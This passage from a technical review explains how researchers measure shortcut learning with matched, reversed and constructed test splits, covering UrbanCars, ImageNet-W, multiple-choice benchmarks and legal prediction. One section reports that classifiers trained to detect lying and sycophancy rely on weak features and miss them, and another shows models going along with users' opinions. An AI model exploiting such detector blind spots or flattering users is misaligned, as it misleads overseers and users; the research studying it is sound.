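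*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) supports this with other models. They were more than 85% accurate on objects that were present and on absent objects chosen at random, but did 8–37% worse on absent objects that usually occur in that kind of scene.

Larger subsets would also reduce the role of luck. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used SpurLens to choose cues for COCO objects, then sorted 6,332 photographs into the four combinations of object and cue, with at least 1,455 in each. Qwen3.5 recognised 61% of objects with the cue and 62% without it, so there was no recognition gap. When the object was absent, the model hallucinated it in 53% of photographs with the cue and 42% of those without. That 11-point difference is far too large to be chance at this sample size. But Hosseini and colleagues found hallucination rates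 of only 6.8% with the cue and 0.3% without it for the same model family, and errors in more than 40% of all photographs suggest a problem in the set-up, so the direction of the hallucination gap is more reliable than its size.

As with the SQuAD thresholds, fresh data would solve the selection problem. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with models that rank photographs by how well they fit a query. They looked for attributes that were more or less common in the top-ranked photographs of faces than in the whole collection, and kept those whose bootstrap interval excluded zero. They then repeated the measurement on a second collection.

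Of the 15 associations that could be compared, 14 had the same sign in both collections. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points in the first collection and 16.8 in the second. Most of the other associations were weaker in the second collection, as expected when associations are selected for being strong in the first. The association for shirts in one model fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

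## Constructed test sets that cross two features

Items in which the cue conflicts with the label are the most informative about a shortcut, but they are rare when the cue and label are strongly correlated. If a cue matches the label 95% of the time, a random test set of 1,000 items has about 50 conflicts. If there are two such independent cues, both conflict with the label in only two or three items. Choosing items from existing data doesn't help much. Kina and Petersen, for example, found only 25 CheXpert images for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. Researchers therefore often build the missing items, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS.

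### Cars, backgrounds and objects

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a set of images in which a model could use two cues, the background and a second object, instead of the car itself. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car pasted in the middle of an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road. To the car's right is an urban or country object, such as a stop sign or a cow.

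The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The two cues are independent, so both conflict with the car in only about 20 images. The 500 test images evenly cover the eight combinations of car, background and object.

Accuracy on the worst group would mostly reflect images in which both cues conflict, and couldn't show which cue did the damage. Li and colleagues therefore start from in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, and measure three gaps from it:

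- The background gap is the change in accuracy when only the background conflicts with the car.
- The object gap is the change when only the object conflicts.
- The combined gap is the change when both conflict.

The table shows these gaps as percentage points lost, so a negative number is a gain. Every network is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and each row is an average over six training runs.

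| Training method | Cue labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
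| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest error. Domain-independent training uses a separate final layer for each value of the cue. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 28.4% when both cues conflicted with the car, far below the 50% expected by chance. Images that were merely hard to classify wouldn't push accuracy that low, so the network must have been using the cues.

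When a method had labels for only one cue, the gap for that cue shrank and the gap for the other grew. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. Debiasing on SQuAD had similar side effects.

### Whether the other cue gains weight

The gap for the other cue can also grow even if the network gives that cue no more weight, because the network can no longer rely on the cue that debiasing removed, as in Alavi's linear model.

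A simple calculation shows how well this fits UrbanCars. Suppose the network's score for the right answer is the sum of contributions from the car, the background and the object, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A cue adds to the score when it matches the car and subtracts the same amount when it conflicts. The network is right when the total is above 0. Contributions of 0.96 for the car, 0.79 for the background and 0.70 for the object reproduce the ordinary network's accuracy to within 2 points, whichever cues conflict. With Φ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution:

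- Only the background conflicts: Φ(0.96 − 0.79 + 0.70) = 81%. The real figure was 82.3%.
- Both conflict: Φ(0.96 − 0.79 − 0.70) = 30%. The real figure was 28.4%.
- The background conflicts and the network ignores the object: Φ(0.96 − 0.79) = 57%.

The last line gives the accuracy expected if debiasing removes the object's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. The domain-independent network trained with object labels got 58.1% when only the background conflicted and 58.4% when both cues did. Losing the object's support is therefore enough to explain why the network's background gap more than doubled. Its accuracy with both cues in conflict rose from 28% to 58%, so it had become more reliable in the worst case.

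Subsampling doesn't fit this explanation. Its accuracy was 33% when only the background conflicted, well below the predicted 57%. Balancing the combinations of car and object leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training images, so the network probably learned less about cars and relied more on the background.

A small gap can also be misleading. The group DRO network trained with object labels still used the object, even though its accuracy fell only 0.5 points when the object alone conflicted. When the background already conflicted, a conflicting object lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 40.8%. When only the object conflicted, the car and background together usually outweighed it.

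Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted, but raised accuracy on the worst combination to 85.8%. Randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

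Some debiasing methods use no cue labels and try to infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes. One of them, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to training images that a briefly trained network got wrong. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long that network was trained. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background much more often than the object, and the method reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but raised the object gap to 13.3. After two passes, its answers matched both about equally, and the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap 5.3.

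In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used UrbanCars to make pairs of images with the same car, changing only the background or the object. Using the same car ensures that neither group happens to contain harder cars. However, they kept only pairs in which the change clearly lowered the network's score for its original answer, so their results can show how a cue's influence spreads through a network, but not how often networks use the cue.

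### A watermark on every ImageNet photograph

Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many of the training photographs for ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, so splitting them by whether the watermark is present would leave one subset empty. The only hint in the ordinary results was ResNet-50's accuracy of 48% on cartons, compared with 76% over all classes.

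Li and colleagues tested the cue by adding a translucent watermark to every validation photograph, and called the new test set ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

Natural subsets contain different photographs, so one subset may be harder than another. ImageNet-W avoids this problem by comparing each photograph with a watermarked copy. But the watermark also covers part of the picture, which could lower accuracy even in a network that didn't associate watermarks with cartons.

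The 26.7-point fall in accuracy therefore overstates reliance on this shortcut. Over all photographs, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so wrong answers of "carton" probably explain little more than a quarter of the fall. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence, because a watermark that only obscured the image would lower accuracy there too.

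Li and colleagues tried other texts and concluded that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. Their results for ResNet-50 support this only in part:

| Watermark | Points lost, all classes | Points gained, cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, in Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| "One two three four five six", in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut" twice, in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut", in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
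| "Shortcut", in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut", in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

They chose the text in the top row partly because it had the largest effect. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so a gain of 4 points amounts to only two photographs. The last two watermarks hardly changed accuracy on cartons but lowered accuracy over all classes by 5 to 8 points, which gives a rough idea of how much any text across the picture would lower it.

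Text can also affect a model because the model has learned to read it. In *SwordBench* (2026), watermarks containing words affected CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, much more than DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. A model trained with captions could therefore lose accuracy on watermarked photographs even if its training data didn't link watermarks to any class.

Li and colleagues also report Whac-A-Mole effects on ImageNet, but the evidence from cartons is weak. When they retrained ResNet-50's final layer on pictures with altered textures, the gain on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs.

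### Two features that always coincide

The training images in UrbanCars include some exceptions to each cue, so a network can learn that the car predicts the label more reliably. In a study of "feature strength" posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, researchers trained classifiers on pairs of features that coincided without exception, such as Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. Language and code both predict the label perfectly, and nothing in the data indicates which is intended. When the researchers tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code, the classifiers sorted the texts by language.

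There is no right answer on the unseen combinations, so accuracy isn't a useful measure. The researchers instead averaged the log-odds in favour of one feature over both combinations:

preference for language = ½ × (log-odds of "Spanish" class on Spanish prose + log-odds of "English" class on English code)

Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose a 95% probability of being in the same class as Spanish code, and English code a 90% probability of being in the same class as English prose. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2, and their average, about 2.6, measures the classifier's preference for language. The average would be negative if the classifier relied on whether the text was code instead. A constant bias towards one of the two classes cancels out, because it raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount.

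The study covered 37 features, including formality, capital letters, lying and harmful advice. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were workable. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a probe on its internal activations.

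They then gave each feature a single rating, much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The ratings were tested by leaving out one pair of features at a time, refitting the ratings on the rest and predicting the missing result. For fine-tuned models, the predictions had an R² of 0.74 (1 would be perfect) and identified the winning feature 92.4% of the time. For probes, the figures were 0.85 and 96.5%. So a feature's strength depends mostly on the feature itself and only a little on which feature it is paired with.

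There were exceptions, mainly with fine-tuning. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones relied on mood. When the researchers made the confident passages sad and the hedged ones happy, the model relied on confidence instead.

### Why weak features matter for detecting lies

Language and leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" and so on) were among the strongest features. The weakest included lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), harmful advice, and a writer's references to being an AI.

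Suppose a classifier is trained to detect sycophancy, and every sycophantic reply in its training data answers a user who is looking for approval. The classifier may learn to recognise those users, and then miss sycophancy towards anyone else. It would still do well on test data from the same source.

One experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model classified passages by emotional tone or by lying. The researchers gave it an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The model put the passage in the unemotional class with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1, although its false statements matched the other class.

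The small model may not know enough to recognise many false statements, which may explain part of the weakness. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3.6-27B made all of these features stronger, though only harmful advice improved a lot. Describing the intended feature in the prompt also helped fine-tuned models, especially the larger one, but did little for probes.

Adding exceptions to the training data also helps. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the intended feature, the classifier also got the other one right in 69% of cases. But it failed mostly on features such as lying, where developers most need the method to work.

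The researchers say that AI tools ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely wrong than right, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The biggest worry is the passages, which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked, and a person only spot-checked. If some supposed lies were true, lying would look weaker than it is. The passage about the tides suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because that passage was clearly false.

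### Matched, reversed and balanced splits

The same items can also provide several test sets that differ only in how the cue is paired with the label. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, did this for a task in which a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. They used 1,300 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. After each solution, they added a sentence in which the user calls it correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure.

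They arranged these opinions in three splits. The matched split has the same correlation between opinions and correctness as the training data, the reversed split swaps the opinions between correct and incorrect solutions, and the balanced split gives correct and incorrect solutions the same mix of opinions.

| Split | Solution | User says "correct" | User says "incorrect" | User is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
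| Matched | Correct | 618 | 65 | 617 |
| Matched | Incorrect | 33 | 1,235 | 32 |
| Reversed | Correct | 33 | 1,235 | 32 |
| Reversed | Incorrect | 618 | 65 | 617 |
| Balanced | Correct | 325 | 650 | 325 |
| Balanced | Incorrect | 325 | 650 | 325 |

All three splits contain the same 2,600 solutions, so the maths is equally hard in each. In training, the opinion "unsure" goes with correct solutions as strongly as the opinion "correct" does, so the planted shortcut isn't quite the same as agreeing with the user.

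Matton and colleagues built similar splits from 582 biographies of attorneys and paralegals, with gender as the cue. The next table gives AUCs averaged over six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models learned to predict both the input text and the label.

| Task | Training | Reversed | Balanced | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
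| Maths | Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| Maths | No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.549 | 0.948 |
| Occupation | Fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| Occupation | Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| Occupation | No fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.789 | 0.814 |

An AUC of 0.062 means the models fine-tuned with the shortcut nearly always scored an incorrect solution above a correct one. The models fine-tuned on balanced data did about equally well on all three splits, so the reversed split isn't much harder in itself. The balanced split alone would be ambiguous, because a model that is simply bad at judging maths could also get an AUC of 0.563.

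The models without fine-tuning did almost as badly on the reversed maths split. They had not seen the planted correlation, so they must already have tended to agree with the user's opinion.

The biographies needed more editing than the maths problems. The reversed split needed 276 male paralegals, but the pool had only 48, so Claude Opus changed the gender in at least 228 biographies. The matched split needed only 33 such changes among paralegals. Traces of editing are more common in the reversed split and could make it harder. But accuracy fell by only 0.02 from the matched to the reversed split for models fine-tuned on balanced data, compared with 0.72 for those fine-tuned with the shortcut, so editing can explain very little of the gap.

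The same edits can reduce a model's reliance on a cue without retraining. Matton and colleagues ran each maths solution through the model with all three opinions and averaged the answers. For the models fine-tuned with the shortcut, this gave an AUC of 0.700 on every split. These models had evidently learned something about whether solutions were correct, but had relied more on the opinions. On the matched split, the AUC fell from 0.961, because the opinion predicts the answer well there.

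## Language-model benchmarks: answerable options, text length and leaked outcomes

The networks tested on UrbanCars had learned its cues from its training images, but developers usually test a large language model on a benchmark without training it on that benchmark. If the ungrammatical sentences in a grammar test happen to be short, the model can't have learned that pattern from the test unless the test leaked into its training text.

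The model can still use two kinds of shortcut. It may have a general habit, such as preferring long answers, that happens to lead to the correct options. Or an item may contain a clue to its answer, such as one option that obviously differs from the others.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much training on the answer options adds for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short text. In earlier work, models that saw only the continuations picked the right one up to 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. Fine-tuning on the continuations raised this to 87%. A model can therefore use much of what the options reveal without having trained on them.

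### A preference for long answers

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested whether models have a general habit of choosing answers by their length. The models chose which of four descriptions fits a photograph, for example of a bird. GPT-4o wrote several versions of each set of descriptions, varying their length. The table shows accuracy on 600 bird photographs, with no species names in the options.

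| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the right option short | Only the right option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues compare the last two columns with the first, but a short description also gives the model fewer details to match with the photograph, which lowers accuracy even when all the options are short. Compared with the second column, GPT-4o loses 18 points when only the right option is short, and o4-mini loses 22. Claude's accuracy doesn't fall, so missing detail could explain its whole drop from 65.3%. But it gains 15 points when only the right option is long, so it may also be somewhat biased toward longer options.

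### Items that models can answer without the question

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for clues that reveal the answer.

A model that gets only the options can succeed in two different ways. In one example from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question. The paper argues that the second strategy takes real skill, so success without the question doesn't prove that a benchmark or a model is flawed.

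Balepur and colleagues therefore flag an item only if it meets two conditions:

1. Strong models answer it correctly from the options alone. They use a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.
2. The models' guess at the missing question doesn't match the real one, according to GPT-5. Its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 82% of the time.

The second condition greatly reduces the number of flagged items. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% were flagged.

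Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the full questions. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others. TruthfulQA, which has only about 25 flagged items, accounts for over a third of this difference. When all the items are pooled, accuracy is 77% for both groups, because flagged items are more common in some of the easier benchmarks.

They also split the same items by the first condition alone. Pooled accuracy was then 84.5% on items that the three models could answer from the options and 69.0% on the rest, a 15.5-point gap in the other direction.

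### Why the definition changes the gap

The two splits divide the items into three groups. The published shares and accuracies imply the figure for the middle group:

(0.49 × 84.5 − 0.12 × 77) / 0.37 = 87%

| Group | Share of items | Accuracy with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the options, flagged | 12% | 77% |
| Answered from the options, not flagged | 37% | 87% |
| Not answered from the options | 51% | 69% |

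Flagged items are easier than those in the bottom row and harder than those in the middle row. Splitting by the flag compares them with both groups combined, which average about 77% accuracy, so the gap disappears. Splitting by options-only success instead moves the 37% to the other side of the comparison, which produces the large gap.

The middle group is probably easy because the models know its subject matter well. Someone who can reconstruct a question from its answer options can usually answer it too. The second condition removes these items from the flagged group, as intended, but puts them in the comparison group.

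Comparing flagged items only with the bottom row would be more informative. Flagged items are 8 points easier in the pooled data, and about 3 points easier if each benchmark counts equally. We'd expect them to be easier if models use cues in the options, but they could also be easier for other reasons.

Some flags must also come from luck. If three models guessed independently on an item with four options and no cues, a majority would be correct 16% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). The models would rarely also guess the question, so most of these correctly guessed items would get a flag. Lucky guesses add ordinary items to the flagged group, which makes any effect of real cues look smaller.

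For ranking models, the flagged items hardly matter. The order of the ten models stayed the same when Balepur and colleagues removed them.

### When a split becomes circular

Splitting items by whether a model can answer them from the options alone, and then comparing the same model's accuracy on the two subsets, is partly circular, because the knowledge that helps it answer without the question also helps it answer with the question. Splitting by whether the model answered the full question correctly would be completely circular, since it would score 100% on one subset and 0% on the other.

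Suppose a model never uses cues in the options once it can see the question. On half the items, which cover familiar topics, it gets 90% right with the question and 60% without it. On the other half, it gets 60% right with the question and 30% without it. Within each half, whether it gets an item right with the question is unrelated to whether it gets that item right without it.

- Items it answers from the options: (0.30 × 90 + 0.15 × 60) / 0.45 = 80%.
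- Items it doesn't: (0.20 × 90 + 0.35 × 60) / 0.55 = 71%.

The gap is 9 points even though the model doesn't use the shortcut. The 15.5-point gap in the real data could therefore come largely from differences in how often the models can answer correctly without the shortcut.

The hypothesis-only classifiers in sentence-pair inference avoid most of this problem because they are separate, simple models that can use little besides the cues. In BenchMarker, the three models that define the subsets are among the ten tested, and five more come from the same companies. Only Cohere's Command R and Command R+ come from a different company, so their accuracy gaps would be the least affected by this problem.

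### A null result on sentence length

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, checked for a shortcut based on sentence length and found no sign of it. The M-GATE benchmark includes a grammar test in 30 languages. Linguists wrote 100 sentences for each language, half of them with an error, and a model has to say whether each sentence has one. In some languages, the sentences with errors were much shorter than the correct ones. Burkert and colleagues examined the four languages where length and errors were most strongly linked, using a simple rule that calls a sentence wrong if it is shorter than the median length for its language.

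| Language | Median length with an error (characters) | Median length without | Sentences the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 24 | 54 | 90 of 100 |
| Assamese | 18 | 28 | 80 of 100 |
| Fijian | 27 | 56 | 76 of 100 |
| Quechua | 30 | 49 | 72 of 100 |

Burkert and colleagues used this rule to make an agreement split. The gaps for nine models ranged from −9.6 to +5.6 points, and six did worse where the rule was right. They conclude that the models don't exploit the correlation, and add that a model has no way to learn it when it sees one sentence at a time with no examples.

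One strength of the split is that each side contains about as many sentences with errors as without, because half the sentences have errors and the threshold is the median. M-GATE's models tend to overlook errors, which lowers accuracy about equally on both sides.

But the null result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sample is small. The rule is right on 318 sentences and wrong on only 82. For a model with around 50% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/318 + 0.25/82), or 6.2 points, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way. None of the nine gaps is clearly different from zero, but any of the true gaps could still be several points.

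A gap that isn't clearly different from zero could still be large enough to matter. To show that a gap is small, a researcher can choose the largest gap that would be unimportant, say 5 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within ±5 points. Burkert and colleagues ran this kind of equivalence test elsewhere in the paper, to check whether a setting that controls randomness affects scores. They required the 90% interval to lie within ±5 points, and noted that many comparisons with about 100 items failed because the samples were too small. The length check would fail too, because even if the measured gap were exactly zero, its 90% interval would extend about 10 points in each direction. Passing would take at least 340 sentences on which the rule is wrong, if the proportions stayed the same.

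The way the sentences were chosen is a bigger problem. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and Burkert and colleagues then kept the hardest ones, using two further models to break ties. All seven models are among the nine in the length check. This selection can hide a shortcut. If a model tends to label short sentences as wrong, it will be right about many short sentences with errors, and those are less likely to qualify. The ones that remain are those that models got wrong even though length pointed to the right answer. In the extreme case, if every sentence had to be one that a particular model misjudged, that model would score 0% on both sides of the comparison, and its accuracy gap would be zero however much it relied on length.

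Burkert and colleagues measured how much this selection affects overall scores. They rescored the models on sentences that would have qualified without the vote of a given company's model. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Meta's models gained 0.11 more than other companies' models, and those from DeepSeek and xAI each gained 0.07 more. Google's and OpenAI's models were hardly affected. The gain for xAI came entirely from newer Grok models that were not used in the selection, so using a different version of the same model doesn't make a split independent.

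Of the nine models in the length check, only Qwen3 235B was neither used in the selection nor made by a company whose model was used. Its gap of −5.4 points shows no sign of the shortcut but has the same wide margin of error. A firmer answer would need sentences that linguists wrote without testing them on any model.

The negative gaps could even reflect the opposite habit, though the data are too noisy to tell. In ordinary text, a longer sentence has more room for mistakes, and a model that more readily judges long sentences to be faulty would do worse where the rule is right.

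### Court summaries that reveal the outcome

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studies items that reveal their answers more directly. The task is to predict whether a claim before the UK Employment Tribunal, such as one for unfair dismissal, was won, lost or had some other outcome. The models get a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both taken from the written judgment. Because the tribunal wrote the judgment after deciding the case, these texts can reveal the outcome. For example, a summary might say that a claim "was struck out".

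Two law PhD students read the same texts as the models for 1,128 test claims. They predicted each outcome and marked any text that revealed it. At least one of them marked 289 claims (26%). Watson and colleagues call these claims "leaky" and the rest "clean", which is a presence split with a leak as the feature.

Watson and colleagues trained most of their models on 32,030 other claims, so these standard classifiers could also learn how leaks are usually worded. All but one did better on leaky claims. The exception, which uses only single words, had a gap of −0.01. The researchers suggest that it can't recognise phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

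A gap is expected here, since any careful reader would do better when the text states the outcome. The gap is still useful, even if it doesn't reveal an odd way of reasoning. Someone who wants a forecast before a hearing won't have a text written after it, so the score on claims without leaked outcomes is a better guide to how the model would do in practice.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Watson and colleagues score models by macro-F1, which averages a measure of precision and recall over the three outcomes. This score depends on how common each outcome is, and the mix may differ between leaky and clean claims. Only 12% of all claims have the outcome "other". At that rate, the leaky subset would contain about 34 such claims, but that outcome would count for a third of the subset's score.

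Watson and colleagues tested reliance more directly by removing suspicious phrases from the text. To find them, they used DeepSeek, a language model, to check the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best classifier uses. It marked 200 as revealing the outcome.

| Version of the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| The 200 phrases removed from the test data only | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
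| Trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases alone give a higher score than that of the two law students, who scored about 51. But removing them from the test data lowers the full classifier's score by only 1.4 points, so it relies on them much less than one might infer from the last row. Other phrases evidently carry much of the same information.

Watson and colleagues conclude from the third row that models can still find useful legal signals once the leaks are removed. This conclusion depends on whether DeepSeek correctly identified the leaks. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently labelled 30 of the phrases as leaks or not. They agreed on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. If the professor labelled half of the phrases as leaks, unrelated labels would agree with the professor's about 50% of the time.

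One of the marked phrases is "unauthorised deduction from", which seems to describe a type of claim about unpaid wages rather than its outcome. If DeepSeek also missed real leaks, the retrained classifier could still be using them, and its score of 61.62 would overstate how well it can forecast. The leaky and clean subsets don't have this weakness, because the law students marked the claims in them.

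## How the cases differ in building subsets, and when a gap means reliance

The table sets out how the researchers in ten of the cases built their subsets.

| Case | Where the candidate came from | Splitting rule | Kind of split | What was balanced | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Mikula and colleagues) | Earlier papers, own observations | Threshold on a number | Mostly close to agreement | Nothing | Exact-match accuracy | Gap between human annotators |
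| Sentence pairs (Gururangan and colleagues) | Writers' habits | Whether a hypothesis-only classifier is right | Agreement | Nothing | Accuracy | None |
| HANS (McCoy and colleagues) | A theory about word overlap | Sentence templates | Agreement | Labels | Accuracy | Human accuracy |
| MNLI cues (Ravuru and Srivastava) | GPT-4o | True-or-false code | Presence, where the cue points to the wrong label | Nothing | Rate of the error the cue predicts | Edits that remove the cue |
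| Chest drains (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | A radiologist's review of errors | Human labels | Presence, positives only | Numbers of positives and drain-free negatives | AUC | None for difficulty |
| Photographs (Hosseini and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Ranking by an object detector | Presence, separately for each label | Subset sizes | Share of "yes" answers | Random orders |
| UrbanCars (Li and colleagues) | Planted | Known from construction | Agreement, for each of two cues | All eight combinations | Accuracy | Each cue varied separately |
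| Opinions on maths (Matton and colleagues) | Planted | Known from construction | Agreement | The solutions themselves | AUC | Models trained on balanced data |
| Multiple choice (Balepur and colleagues) | Known weakness of such tests | Whether models answer without the question | Agreement | Nothing | Accuracy | Check on whether models guessed the question |
| Grammar test (Burkert and colleagues) | Skewed sentence lengths | Median length | Agreement | Labels, roughly | Accuracy | None |

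The cases differ mainly in whether researchers sorted existing items into subsets or made new ones. Researchers who sorted existing items balanced little beyond the labels and the subset sizes, so their subsets could differ in many other ways. Making new items let researchers control more of these differences. Matton and colleagues controlled the most, because both sides of their comparison contain the same maths solutions.

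Each control also addresses only some of the rival explanations. Human accuracy helps show whether a gap comes from natural difficulty, and random orders help show whether it comes from luck. Edits keep most of the item the same but can have side effects, so Alavi recommends comparing them with a placebo edit, such as swapping one background for another of the same type.

How researchers generate candidate features limits which shortcuts they can find. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ranked single words by how strongly they correlate with a label. The top ten were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight groups that annotators had marked, whereas GPT-4o's rules had covered six of those groups. Testing only the strongest correlations may therefore miss a shortcut the model relies on.

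### Confounding by natural difficulty

A confounder is another property that affects accuracy and is more common in one subset than in the other. Suppose a model ignores the cue and gets 90% of easy items and 60% of hard items right, with or without the cue. But 80% of the items with the cue are easy, compared with 40% of those without it.

- With the cue: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%.
- Without the cue: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%.

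The gap is 12 points even though the model doesn't use the cue, because the subsets have different shares of easy items. It equals the difference in those shares (0.4) times the difference in accuracy between easy and hard items (30 points). The same calculation helps in judging how much a confounder could matter. If the shares differed by only 0.1, difficulty would account for 3 points, and a 12-point gap would need another explanation.

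Confounding can also hide reliance. If the shares were reversed, difficulty alone would produce a gap of −12 points, and a cue that raised accuracy by 12 points would leave no gap.

Researchers who compare a model's accuracy across groups of people have the same problem. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally has unequal accuracy when the data differ between groups. What to hold constant depends on how they differ:

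- If only the inputs differ (one group is older, say, but age affects risk in the same way in both), the fair comparison is between people with similar inputs.
- If only the frequency of the label differs, it is between people with the same label, provided that the model isn't told who belongs to which group.
- If the same input goes with different outcomes in the two groups, neither comparison guarantees equal accuracy.

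The disagreement over chest drains and MedCLIP was partly about which negatives to include in each group, because that choice affected the size of the gap.

### Comparing like with like

Suppose each subset in the example has 1,000 items, each labelled as easy or hard. Several methods can remove the confounding.

The simplest way to control for difficulty is to compare accuracy within each level of difficulty. The gap is then zero for both easy and hard items, which is the right answer. However, only 200 of the hard items have the cue, and every further property divides the data again. Three yes-or-no properties make eight groups, so the 1,651 SQuAD questions in the worse word-distance subset would leave about 200 per group. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* accepts smaller groups in order to isolate each of its shortcuts.

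Matching discards items until both subsets have the same mix. Here the researcher could keep 400 easy and 200 hard items in each subset. Accuracy would be 80% on both, but the researcher would lose 800 of the 2,000 items.

Reweighting keeps everything and counts some items more than others. To make both subsets 60% easy, each hard item with the cue gets a weight of 2 and each easy one a weight of 0.75. The weighted accuracy is then 78% on both sides. Uneven weights make the result noisier, and a common measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

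effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the items with the cue, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.75² + 200 × 2²) = 800, so the 1,000 weighted items are about as informative as 800 unweighted ones. The effective sample size falls quickly when a combination is rare. If only 20 of the items with the cue were hard, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would be about 120. If none were hard, weighting could not make up for their absence.

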